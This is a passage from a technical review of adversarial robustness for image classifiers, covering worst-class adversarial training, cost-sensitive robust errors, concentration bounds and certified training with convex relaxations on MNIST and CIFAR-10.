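Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, short for worst-class adversarial training, started from a TRADES network with an average robust accuracy of 46% under a PGD attack and only 23% in its worst class. They first tried setting the weight of that class by hand. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 helped the worst class at almost no cost to the average, but going on to 0.25 made both worse. With ten classes to balance, finding good weights this way would take a great many attempts. WAT finds them during training:

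1. Set aside some labelled images for validation. Give equal weights to the loss of each class and to the overall average loss. With ten classes there are eleven losses, so each weight starts at 1/11.
2. Update the network to lower the weighted sum of these losses on the training images.
3. Measure each of the eleven losses on the validation images.
4. Make each weight proportional to exp(η × the sum of that loss over all rounds so far), where η is a constant that the developer chooses.
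5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then select one of the networks from along the way.

The fourth step comes from Hedge, an algorithm for playing repeated games against an opponent. Hedge adds up past losses, so a class whose loss stays higher than the others' gains weight quickly. If η is 0.1 and the loss for cats exceeds the loss for cars by 0.5 in every round, cats have 2.7 times the weight of cars after 20 rounds (e¹) and about 148 times after 100 rounds (e⁵).

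Li and Liu also prove a bound, but it covers less than one might expect. It takes the lowest validation loss that each class reached in any round and limits the highest of these. Each class may have reached its lowest loss in a different round. Suppose the losses for cats and dogs are 0.2 and 0.9 in one round, and 0.9 and 0.2 in the next. The quantity in the theorem is then 0.2, although both networks have a worst-class loss of 0.9. The case for WAT therefore depends on its test results. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the battery of attacks that Lai and colleagues also used:

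| Training | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| WAT, η = 0.01 | 47.7% | 22.6% |
| WAT, η = 0.05 | 47.1% | 28.1% |
| WAT, η = 0.1 | 46.0% | 30.1% |
| WAT, η = 0.5 | 44.0% | 31.1% |

As the worst class improves, each further point it gains lowers the average by much more. Between the first two settings of η, the worst class gains 5.5 points and the average loses 0.6. Between the last two, the worst class gains one point and the average loses two.

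Li and Liu rank such trade-offs by subtracting the relative loss in the average from the relative gain in the worst class. For WAT with η at 0.1, the gain is 0.39 and the loss is 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.33 when calculated from unrounded values. The formula gives odd results when the worst class starts near zero. In one CIFAR-100 test, a version of FRL raised the worst class from 1% to 2% and lowered the average from 24.87% to 22.39%. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the worst class gained one correctly classified image while the whole test set lost about 250. The score for this result is 0.90, far above any that WAT achieved on CIFAR-10.

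### A bound from the confusion matrix

Jin and colleagues approached the problem through their confusion matrix of attacked images, with a column for each seed class and zeros for correct labels. They show that the worst-class robust error on new data, which is the largest column sum, is at most

ν × (spectral norm of the matrix on the training data) + (a term that depends on the network and the amount of data)

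with high probability. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a list of numbers when it multiplies it. The second term grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images. Bounds of this type tend to be far too loose to give a useful percentage for a deep network. This one also covers simpler networks than those in the experiments, and only L2 attacks. It serves mainly as a reason to reduce the spectral norm during training.

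How good a reason it is depends on ν, which can be as large as the square root of the number of classes, or 3.16 for ten. In a million random matrices, Jin and colleagues never found a value above 1.16. Trained networks don't produce random matrices, though, and some simple cases behave differently. Let e be the worst-class error in each:

| Pattern of errors among ten classes | Worst-class error | Spectral norm |
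|---|---|---|
| One class has errors, all with the same target | e | e |
| One class has errors, spread evenly over nine targets | e | e/3 |
| Nine classes have errors, all with the tenth as target | e | 3e |

In the second row, where a single class is very weak, ν has to be 3. A tight bound would be most useful in this case. The table also shows that the spectral norm depends on which classes the errors go to.

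One can't train directly on the matrix because its entries are counts, which usually stay the same when the network's weights change slightly. Jin and colleagues replaced each count with a smooth measure of how wrong the network's outputs are for the images in that cell. They then weighted the penalty on each pair of classes by how much the spectral norm would rise if that pair's cell rose. Benz and colleagues had tried using the confusion matrix as a penalty in 2020, but they either lost a lot of accuracy or barely changed the imbalance.

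Jin and colleagues give another reason not to reweight whole classes. In an adversarially trained network, they found that the least robust class on the training images was not the least robust class on the test images, so weights based on the training images would help the wrong class. When they fine-tuned the network with FRL or with FAAL, a 2024 method that trains against the worst mix of classes, the class accuracies on the two sets of images agreed even less.

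This might explain why FRL missed its 5-point limits. Li and Liu set their weights from validation images, and so did Xu and colleagues, who held out 300 per class, so Jin and colleagues are not quite right to describe reweighting methods in general as relying on training performance. The measured disagreement between training and test results is a better argument than this description.

### What the gains cost

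The fairest comparisons are between methods that one group ran from the same starting point. The results below show changes in robust accuracy relative to plain TRADES, all on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Li and Liu's version of TRADES had a robust accuracy of 21.7% in the worst class and 48.6% on average, and Jin and colleagues' version had 20.7% and 49.1%.

| Method | Who ran it | Worst class | Average |
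|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights (Benz and colleagues) | Li and Liu | +7.5 | −8.3 |
| FRL, with weights and budgets | Li and Liu | +4.4 | −2.7 |
| WAT | Li and Liu | +8.4 | −2.6 |
| WAT | Jin and colleagues | +10.0 | −2.9 |
| CFA | Jin and colleagues | +5.8 | +1.1 |
| FAAL | Jin and colleagues | +12.9 | −0.6 |
| Spectral penalty | Jin and colleagues | +14.2 | +0.7 |

CFA, a method from 2023, gives weaker classes smaller training budgets, whereas FRL gives them larger ones. Both methods beat plain TRADES in the worst class, so it is hard to say which approach is right in general.

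Early methods improved the worst class but noticeably lowered the average, which newer methods hardly lower. Still, each group's method did best in that group's own tests, and Jin and colleagues report the best result for each method. At a worst-class accuracy of 34.9%, the attack still works on about two thirds of the images in that class.

The effect on average robustness also depends on which network is fine-tuned. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a larger TRADES network, worst-class robustness rose from 23.2% to 36.3% and the average rose from 52.5% to 53.5%. When they started from a more robust network, trained with TRADES and small changes to the weights, the worst class rose from 25.8% to 37.6%, but the average fell from 56.2% to 54.5%.

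They also fine-tuned a much stronger network, which other researchers had trained with a million extra computer-generated images. Before fine-tuning, its worst-class accuracy was 35.1% and its average was 63.3%. The spectral penalty achieved about the same worst-class accuracy on the larger TRADES network, but with an average almost ten points lower. More data and a bigger network had thus helped the weakest class about as much as methods designed for it, which fits the high correlation in the GF-Score results. Fine-tuning then raised the worst class to 39.3% and lowered the average to 62.7%, so the two approaches can be combined, though fine-tuning then adds less.

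On harder datasets, the gains are small in absolute terms. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 50 test images each, fine-tuning raised the worst class from 0% to 4%, or two images.

### Where the errors go

A better worst-class score doesn't show which errors became rarer. A gain of 14.2 points for cats means that the network correctly classifies 142 more out of 1,000 cat images under attack. It might previously have misclassified all 142 as dogs, in which case the gain wouldn't help someone concerned only about cats being misclassified as trucks.

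Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of class-by-class methods in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*. They use training data in which some classes are rare. In their version of CIFAR-10, the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. Under attack, their network often mistook rare classes for particular common ones.

Their method attacks a sample of the training images every ten epochs and records the labels. For each seed class i and target class j, it then multiplies three numbers:

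- the share of attacked images from class i that the network labels j
- the square root of class j's size relative to the largest class
- a measure of how close the two classes are inside the network

For each seed class, it keeps the three targets with the highest products. Training then adds a penalty whenever the true class does not outscore one of those targets by a set margin. The penalty therefore applies to chosen pairs of classes instead of to a whole class.

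Zhao and colleagues tested the method with and without the pair margins, changing nothing else. Under a PGD attack, adding the margins raised robust accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes from 24.6% to 27.1% and lowered the average over all classes from 35.4% to 34.9%. Under AutoAttack and with a larger network, the full method beat plain TRADES by 5.4 points on the rare classes and 1.5 points on average. In the same test, DAFA, a 2024 method that adapts training to each class, gained 3.4 and 0.4 points.

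None of these is a worst-class score, because the rarest 80% includes eight of the ten classes. They also don't show whether the margins reduced errors on the chosen pairs, since the comparison covers only per-class accuracy. The method picks targets that are common, similar to the seed class and frequently confused with it, regardless of harm. A developer who knew how harmful each error was could use those values in place of the class sizes in the product.

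Protecting a seed class can also make it a more frequent target. Benz and colleagues gave cats 100 times the weight of any other class in ordinary training, then measured accuracy without an attack. Accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%, and average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from about 94% to 57%. Benz and colleagues don't report which labels the misclassified images received, but the extra weight probably led the network to label many of them as cats. If the protected class were "harmless file", the same side effect would let more malware through.

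## Setting the costs, and the case for leaving them equal

A developer who wants to protect particular pairs of classes first has to decide how much harm each error does. The rules for this come from cost-sensitive learning, which studies classifiers whose errors have unequal costs and predates the work on adversarial examples. Elkan (2001) set out most of these rules in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

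### Expected cost and its conditions

Suppose a classifier gives each class j a probability P(j | x) for an input x. The expected cost of choosing the label k is

Σ_j P(j | x) × C_jk

and the best label is the one with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the most probable one. Elkan's example is a large credit card payment that a bank may sensibly refuse even though it is probably legitimate.

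With two classes, the rule becomes a threshold. Let p be the probability that a file is malware, a the cost of flagging a harmless file and b the cost of passing malware, and let correct labels cost nothing. Flagging the file has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and passing it has an expected cost of p × b. Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − p) × a ≤ p × b

p ≥ a / (a + b)

The threshold is 50% when costs are equal and 1/11, or about 9%, with the ten-to-one costs that Xin and colleagues chose for skin lesions. Ling and Sheng (2008) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that costs and class frequencies are interchangeable, so doubling the cost of missed malware has the same effect as doubling the share of malware. Many developers therefore rebalance the training data. Elkan recommends leaving the data unchanged and applying the threshold to the classifier's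 probabilities, because rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that some standard learning methods produce.

In a sensible cost matrix, a wrong label costs more than the right one for every true class. If there are only two classes and this fails for one of them, giving every input the same label minimizes the cost. With more classes, no label should cost at least as much as another for every true class, because there would never be a reason to choose it.

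Cost matrices for robustness often fail this test. If mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is the only error that counts, answering "stop" is never penalised, so a useless classifier that always answers "stop" has a cost-sensitive robust error of zero. Zhang and Evans avoided this by keeping the ordinary classification loss in training. When tuning, they also accepted only networks that mislabelled less than 4% of the unaltered validation digits, or 35% of the CIFAR-10 images.

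Elkan's other condition is that all the costs are measured from the same baseline. The cost matrix supplied with a well-known dataset of German bank loans breaks this condition. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to a correct decision. A bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money afterwards whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should cost the same. If refusing costs 0, lending to a defaulter costs 5 and lending to a good borrower costs −1, a gain.

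The mistake changes the totals but not the choice between classifiers. The two matrices differ by exactly 1 for each good borrower, and the number of good borrowers is the same for every classifier tested on the same applicants. Under both matrices, the bank should refuse an applicant whose chance of default is above 1/6. The totals matter when someone compares different groups of applicants or divides a cost by a baseline, as Ferrer proposes.

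Elkan showed that in ordinary cost-sensitive learning, adding the same constant to every entry of the cost matrix leaves the best decisions unchanged. This result does not carry over to robustness, because in Zhang and Evans's measures a zero means that an error is not counted. Adding 1 to every entry would therefore include all the errors the developer meant to leave out.

### When an attacker picks the error

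Ordinary cost-sensitive learning assumes that errors occur at their natural rates. A very costly error that almost never happens adds little to the expected cost, so a developer can reasonably accept it. But an attacker can look for that error and cause it as often as the budget allows.

Zhang and Evans tested how much ordinary cost-sensitive training helps against this. They used handwritten digits and allowed perturbations of up to 0.2 in the L-infinity norm. They set the cost of misreading a digit as a larger one to the square of the difference between the two, and the cost of misreading it as a smaller one to 0.1.

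| Training | Average cost, unaltered images | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Cost-sensitive | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Overall robustness | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Cost-sensitive robustness | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Cost-sensitive training reduced the natural cost by 70% but left the robust cost at 85.197, the highest value this matrix allows on the test set. Zhang and Evans therefore could not rule out any costly misclassification of any test image, though real attacks might succeed less often. The network trained for overall robustness had a far lower robust cost, but its errors on unaltered images cost almost five times as much as the ordinary network's.

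### The defender's harm and the attacker's gain

The error that hurts a defender most may be one that no attacker wants. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer have separate payoffs:

| Outcome | Filter's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam let through | −1 | 20 |
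| Good mail delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Good mail blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can add words to a message at a cost of 1 per word, so it is worth adding up to 20 words to disguise it. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. With a payoff of −10 for blocking good mail, the filter should block a message under the expected-cost rule only if the chance of spam is above 11/13, or about 85%.

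Dalvi and colleagues ran the game on 2,412 good messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged and all 481 when the spammer added words. They then built a filter that also estimates how likely each message is to be disguised spam. It missed 93 and blocked no good mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

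These results depend on building the new filter with knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. It is designed for a spammer who makes the lowest-cost change that would fool the old filter. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary might get past it more often, so the 93 is not a limit on what an attacker could achieve. In a longer simulation where both sides kept adapting, the filter's payoff swung between two levels without settling.

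In this game, blocking good mail is by far the filter's worst error, but the spammer gains nothing from it. A developer who copied the filter's costs into a robust cost matrix would put most of the weight on attacks that no spammer would carry out. Marking good mail as spam should have a high cost in the matrix for ordinary errors and a cost of zero in the matrix for attacks. Zhang and Evans make the same distinction for malware. The zero would be wrong if someone else had a reason to cause the error, such as a competitor who wants a company's mail to go to spam.

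When several targets are within reach, the attacker will choose the one with the highest gain, and the defender suffers whatever harm goes with it. If G_jk is the attacker's gain, the cost of an input x from class j is

C_jt, where t is the class in R(x) with the highest G_jt

This equals the costliest-target cost when ranking the targets by the attacker's gain gives the same order as ranking them by the defender's harm. Otherwise, the costliest-target cost is an upper limit and the cautious choice for a defender who has to guess what attackers want.

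Considering what an attacker gains also helps identify which direction of error matters. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, propose protecting chosen classes, possibly by accepting lower accuracy on the others. They argue that a machine that reads dollar bills, for example, should be most accurate on large bills because attackers profit most from those. But an attacker who alters a one-dollar bill profits when the machine reads it as a hundred. Here the hundred is the target class, and recognising real hundred-dollar bills more accurately would not prevent the attack.

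### Zeros and ones, graded harms and groups

The simplest cost matrices contain only zeros and ones. Zhang and Evans tried putting ones in the cells for a single pair of classes, for all errors from one seed class, for all errors into one target class, and for larger sets of up to 45 of the 90 cells. Such a matrix is easy to fill in because the developer only has to decide which errors matter.

Graded costs need more thought because they can give some classes much more weight than others. Zhang and Evans's squared differences assign a cost of 81 to turning a 0 into a 9 and 1 to turning an 8 into a 9, which seems reasonable for forged cheques. But if only changes to a larger digit count, the 0s and 1s make up 21% of the test images and 60% of the highest possible total cost, because small digits can change to more digits and by larger amounts. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans counted only errors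 that start from vehicles, and made the cost of labelling a vehicle as an animal ten times that of labelling it as another vehicle.

The costs used in training can differ from the harms. Luo and colleagues keep two tables, one with the harm of each error and one with its weight in the training loss. All the training weights start at 1. The procedure raises the weight of the most harmful error in small steps, retraining each time, until accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to a limit set by the developer. It then undoes the last step and moves on to the next most harmful error. Raising the weight of the worst error can therefore use up all the accuracy the developer was willing to give up.

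With many classes, it is easier to sort them into groups and count only the errors that cross between groups. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) defines a hierarchical adversarial example as an altered input that the network gives a label from a different group, after labelling the original correctly. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so this puts a one in 48 of the 90 off-diagonal cells of the cost matrix and leaves out errors within a group, such as mistaking a cat for a dog.

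Untargeted attacks are a poor test of this kind of robustness because they mostly find errors within a group. Ma and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, and when an untargeted attack made it misclassify an image, the wrong class was still in the right group about three quarters of the time. They therefore wrote an attack that tries each class outside the right group in turn and stops at the first success.

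They also designed a network in separate parts. One part chooses the group, and each group has another part that chooses a class within it. The probability of a class is the product of the two:

P(class | x) = P(class | x, group) × P(group | x)

Ma and colleagues trained each part separately on attacked images and compared the result with a single network. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

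| Network and training | Correct class, no attack | Correct group, untargeted attack | Withstood attack on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, PGD | 84.3% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| In parts, PGD | 79.8% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Single, TRADES | 79.7% | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| In parts, TRADES | 77.8% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

The single networks look slightly better under the untargeted attack, but the networks built in parts do better under the attack that aims at the other group. A developer who relied on the untargeted test would have picked the wrong design. In another experiment, adding a penalty for labels in the wrong group raised the share of images kept in the correct group under untargeted attacks, but robustness to the group attack fell from 77.4% to 22.3%.

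The evidence for the design itself is weaker. It gained about ten points on a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100. On all 100 classes, it gained 0.4 points with PGD training and 0.1 with TRADES under the strongest attack, or four images and one image out of the 1,000 tested. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by about ten points. Even the 7.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 may come partly from network size. The design's parts are smaller than the single network, and a single network as small as one of the parts withstood the attack on 77.4% of images, only about two points fewer than the design.

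### Why one might leave the costs equal

All of this assumes that someone knows what the classifier is for, and researchers developing a new training method usually don't. Drummond and Holte (2005) observe that an intended use may suggest a measure, but that the right measure is much less clear in research, where people have traditionally defaulted to the error rate. Overall robust error is the natural equivalent for adversarial inputs.

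Equal weights also let people compare models. RobustBench can rank its models because it gives them all the same test. If developers chose their own cost matrices, the percentages wouldn't be comparable, and a developer could pick the matrix on which their own model did best.

People may also reuse a model for a new purpose. Confusing trucks with cars may not matter in a program that counts free parking spaces, but it matters in one that charges tolls. If the developer of the parking program did not defend against that error and someone later used the same network for tolls, drivers might have a reason to exploit it. The developer of a model that anyone can download cannot foresee all its uses.

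These are good reasons to publish the overall robust error, but not to publish it alone. As an alternative when the uses are unknown, Drummond and Holte mention comparing classifiers by their expected cost over a range of cost matrices. The break-even cost in the traffic-sign example is a small case of this, since readers who disagree about the costs can each use it to find the better model. If a developer publishes the whole table of pairwise errors, every user can calculate the robust cost with their own costs.

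Equal costs are harder to defend in training when the classifier's use is known. Zhang and Evans argue that training for overall robustness uses much of a network's capacity on errors that don't matter. A malware detector's developer doesn't need to treat missed malware and false alarms as equally bad. A matrix with roughly the right costs will usually serve them better than one with equal costs, though the main danger is setting a cost to zero by mistake.

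### What a mistaken zero does

Zhang and Evans add a penalty to the training loss for every image whose seed class has some costly target. For an image of class j, it is

log(1 + Σ_k C_jk × exp(−m_k))

where m_k is the guaranteed lower bound on the true class's lead over class k within the budget, so a positive m_k rules that target out. With only one target in the sum, the penalty is:

| Entry in the cost matrix | Penalty if m_k = 5 | Penalty if m_k = −5 |
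|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an error's entry in the cost matrix is zero, the penalty is the same whether the image is provably safe from that error or completely unprotected, so training doesn't push the network to become robust to it. The ordinary classification loss still discourages the error on unaltered images, but the results for the ordinary network above suggest that this helps little under attack. A small positive entry gives much more protection than you would expect from its size. At 0.1, the penalty for an unprotected image is still more than half as large as at 1.

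The test results won't show the mistake if the developer uses the same matrix for testing. If only stop → speed limit counts, model B from the traffic-sign example would still have a cost-sensitive robust error of 2% even if an attacker could turn every stop sign into a yield sign. A developer who isn't sure that a misclassification is harmless can give it a small cost and publish the pairwise robust error for it alongside the cost-sensitive robust error.

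### Is overall robustness out of reach?

Zhang and Evans have another argument for narrowing the goal. They cite a proof that no classifier with a constant rate of ordinary errors can be robust overall if the data have a property called concentration. The proof comes from *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018). Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues restate the result in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) and test whether it applies to images.

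Take all the inputs that a classifier mislabels without any attack. They form its error region, and α is the probability that a natural input falls in it. An attacker with a budget of ε can succeed from any input within a distance of ε from the region, because they can move the input into it. The theorem is

share of inputs open to attack ≥ h(α, ε)

The quantity h is the smallest share of the inputs that a region can contain after it is widened by ε in all directions, given that it contained at least a share α before. It depends on the data and not on the classifier. Data are concentrated if even this smallest share is close to 100%. Mahloujifar and colleagues give an example in which any region with 1% of the inputs is a short distance from 99% of them.

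For one kind of data, the answer is exact. If every number in the input follows its own standard normal distribution and the budget is in the L2 norm, the region that grows most slowly is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, give the formula

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

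where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

The following illustration applies the formula to a narrower goal and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of normally distributed inputs, but only one in a hundred of those errors is harmful. The harmful errors then make up 0.01% of the inputs. If both regions are half-spaces, the boundary of the 1% region is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, and the boundary of the 0.01% region is 3.72 from it. The shares of inputs open to attack are:

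| Budget, in standard deviations | Error region of 1% | Error region of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 37% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 24% |
| 4 | 95% | 61% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 90% |

Counting only a hundredth as many errors moves the boundary by just 1.39 standard deviations. This matters a lot against an attacker with a small budget, but very little against one with a large budget. An input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 such numbers, would typically lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre, so both boundaries are close by comparison. Counting fewer errors therefore improves robustness only slowly, and the theorem still applies to the harmful errors alone unless the classifier never makes them without an attack.

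Photographs are not normally distributed, however, and they do not seem to be concentrated enough for the theorem to matter much. Prescott and colleagues searched for half-spaces that grow slowly on real images. For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, they estimate that concentration alone would allow robustness above 93%, up from an earlier estimate of about 82%. The networks in the previous section had robust accuracies between 40% and 63% at the same budget. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main reason current classifiers are vulnerable.

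Their estimate shows that a suitable error region exists, but not that anyone can train a classifier to have it. It also ignores the labels, since the half-space can be anywhere, including places where a real classifier would make no errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the labels are essential to understanding the limits, and the true limit may well be below 93%. Still, Zhang and Evans's claim depends on a condition that the evidence from images is against. Overall robustness is hard to achieve on CIFAR-10, but this theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

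The practical case for a narrower goal is stronger. Luo and colleagues point out that moving the boundary between two classes to protect some inputs can expose others on the other side, which is easier to accept if the newly exposed errors are harmless. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, tested a simpler goal directly by training networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images with two to ten labels, merging the remaining classes into one called "other". They then judged every network by whether an attacker could move an image into or out of one chosen class.

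Averaged over 20 random orderings of the classes, robustness changed little between ten labels and six, but networks with four or two labels were clearly more robust. Without attacks, the networks with more labels were slightly more accurate. Qian and colleagues got the gain in robustness by removing distinctions between classes, so it is only indirect evidence for a developer who needs to keep all ten labels and give some of the errors a lower cost.

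## Proving robustness to chosen errors with convex bounds

Zhang and Evans tested the narrower goal directly, with networks that keep all ten labels but defend only against the errors that matter. Their proofs compare the true class's score with that of one wrong class at a time. This comparison is easiest to follow in a classifier with no hidden layers.

### One check for each target

A linear classifier gives class k the score w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights, one for each number in the input, and b_k is a constant. The true class y therefore leads class k by

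(w_y − w_k) · x + (b_y − b_k)

Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to ε. To shrink this lead as much as possible, they move every number by the full ε in whichever direction hurts the true class. The lead then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences, which is the L1 norm of w_y − w_k. Under an L2 budget, the largest possible fall is ε times the L2 norm. Mathematicians call the norm that multiplies ε the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. As Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) prove in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, a correct label survives every change within the budget if, for each wrong class k,

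lead over class k > ε × (dual norm of w_y − w_k)

Here is a made-up input of three numbers with two wrong classes, A and B:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the true class | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weight differences | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 3, −2, 1 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 2 | 6 |
| Lead after the worst change, ε = 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Class B's score starts further below the true class's score than class A's does, but the attacker can raise only B's score above it. If confusing the input with B is harmless, the developer can skip the check for B and count the input as robust without changing the classifier.

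### From a linear classifier to a network

Most of the networks in this section use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. This makes the lead a piecewise linear function of the input, and the time needed to find its exact minimum within the budget can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) avoids this exact calculation by replacing each unit with a looser version that is easier to analyse.

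They begin by working out the range of values that can enter each unit. For the first layer, this is the linear calculation again: the value for the unaltered input, plus or minus ε times the sum of the unit's absolute weights. Let the range run from ℓ to u. There are three cases:

- If ℓ is at least zero, the output equals the input.
- If u is at most zero, the output is zero.
- If the range crosses zero, the output z for an input v may lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). In symbols, z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z ≤ u(v − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

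The loosened network can produce every list of scores that the real one can, and some others. If the true class leads class k throughout this larger set, it also leads class k under every real attack. Finding the smallest lead over each wrong class is now a separate linear program, a standard kind of problem in which all the constraints are linear.

However, the triangles allow some impossible combinations of outputs. For example, suppose two hidden units receive the same number, between −1 and 1, and the true class's lead is 0.3 minus the first unit's output plus the second's. The outputs always cancel, so the lead is always 0.3. But when the shared number is 0, the triangle lets the first unit output 0.5 while the second outputs 0. The linear program therefore finds a lead of −0.2 and cannot prove robustness.

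Locus Lab (2019), which developed the method, shows the same thing in an experiment with twelve points on a plane. The linear program certified eight. For three others, the network's decision boundary cut through the region the attacker could reach, so no proof was possible. The remaining point was visibly safe, but the program couldn't prove it.

Solving a linear program for every image and target is also too slow for training. Wong and Kolter use the fact that each such program has a dual, a second program in which any allowed solution gives a value no higher than the minimum of the first. They don't need the best solution, so they compute a reasonable one by passing numbers through a second network built from the same weights. The result is J_k, the guaranteed lower bound on the lead over class k that appeared as m_k in the penalty of the previous section:

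smallest real lead ≥ smallest lead in the loosened network ≥ J_k

On ordinary networks, Locus Lab writes, the relaxation is far too loose to be useful, which fits the 100% pairwise errors of the digit network without robustness training. Wong and Kolter's remedy is to train the network so that the bounds themselves become good. For each training image, they minimize

log(1 + Σ_k exp(−J_k))

where k runs over all the wrong classes. This is never lower than the ordinary classification loss under the worst attack within the budget, so pushing it down limits what any attacker can do.

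### Putting the costs into training

Zhang and Evans changed this loss in two ways. Their full objective is

(1/N) Σ_i loss(x_i, y_i) + α × Σ_j (1/N_j) Σ_(i in class j) log(1 + Σ_k C_jk × exp(−J_k(x_i)))

where the outer sum over j includes only seed classes with some non-zero cost.

The term before the plus sign is the ordinary classification loss on unaltered images, and the constant α sets the weight of robustness relative to that loss. In a test where the digit 9 was the only seed class that mattered, raising α lowered the cost-sensitive robust error but raised the error on unaltered images.

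Dividing by N_j gives each costly seed class the same total weight, however many training images it has. The logarithm is the penalty from the previous section, and it equals Wong and Kolter's loss for that image when every cost is 1.

### What it achieved on digits

For MNIST, Zhang and Evans used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained it for 60 passes through the data, with an L-infinity budget that grew to 0.2 over the first 20. Their baseline was the same network trained with Wong and Kolter's loss, which is the one described earlier with an overall robust error of 13.80%.

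They then trained a new network for each of 13 cost matrices of zeros and ones. The table gives the number of test images without a proof against the errors that count, calculated from the published percentages:

| Errors that count | Cells of the matrix | Baseline | Cost-sensitive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 → 5 | 1 | 34 | 4 | 88% |
| 4 → 9 | 1 | 99 | 10 | 90% |
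| 0 → any other digit | 9 | 36 | 9 | 75% |
| 2 → any other digit | 9 | 148 | 38 | 74% |
| 8 → any other digit | 9 | 217 | 56 | 74% |
| Any other digit → 1 | 9 | 198 | 12 | 94% |
| Any other digit → 5 | 9 | 282 | 26 | 91% |
| Any other digit → 8 | 9 | 473 | 49 | 90% |
| Ten random pairs | 10 | 352 | 153 | 57% |
| Ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 671 | 423 | 37% |
| Odd digit → any other digit | 45 | 733 | 506 | 31% |
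| Even digit → any other digit | 45 | 647 | 465 | 28% |

For 4 → 9, the rate fell from 10.08% to 1.02%. The error on unaltered images stayed between 2.5% and 3.5% in every task, compared with 3.39% for the baseline.

Zhang and Evans expected the method to help most when few cells count, and broadly it did. But the gain also depended on which cells counted. It was clearly larger for the ten random pairs than for the ten most vulnerable pairs. Protecting one target class also worked better than protecting one seed class, although both involve nine cells.

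A possible reason is that a network can easily protect against errors into a single target class, such as class 1, by slightly lowering that class's score for every image. Protecting the 8s requires keeping the scores of nine other classes below that of class 8. The network could likewise raise the score of class 8 for every image, but the 8s were much harder to defend in the first place.

### Photographs and graded costs

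The CIFAR-10 networks had four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the L-infinity budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The baseline mislabelled 31.80% of the images without any attack.

| Errors that count | Robust error, baseline | Robust error, cost-sensitive | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog → bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
| Cat → plane | 9.30% | 2.60% | 28.63% |
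| Dog → any other class | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
| Truck → any other class | 35.60% | 15.40% | 31.55% |
| Any other class → deer | 16.99% | 3.77% | 26.69% |
| Any other class → ship | 9.42% | 3.06% | 24.80% |
| Animal → vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |
| Vehicle → animal | 12.07% | 8.00% | 27.60% |

Single pairs and single targets again gained more than single seed classes. Even when all the robustness training focused on protecting dogs, 28.9% of the dog images still had no proof of robustness at this small perturbation budget.

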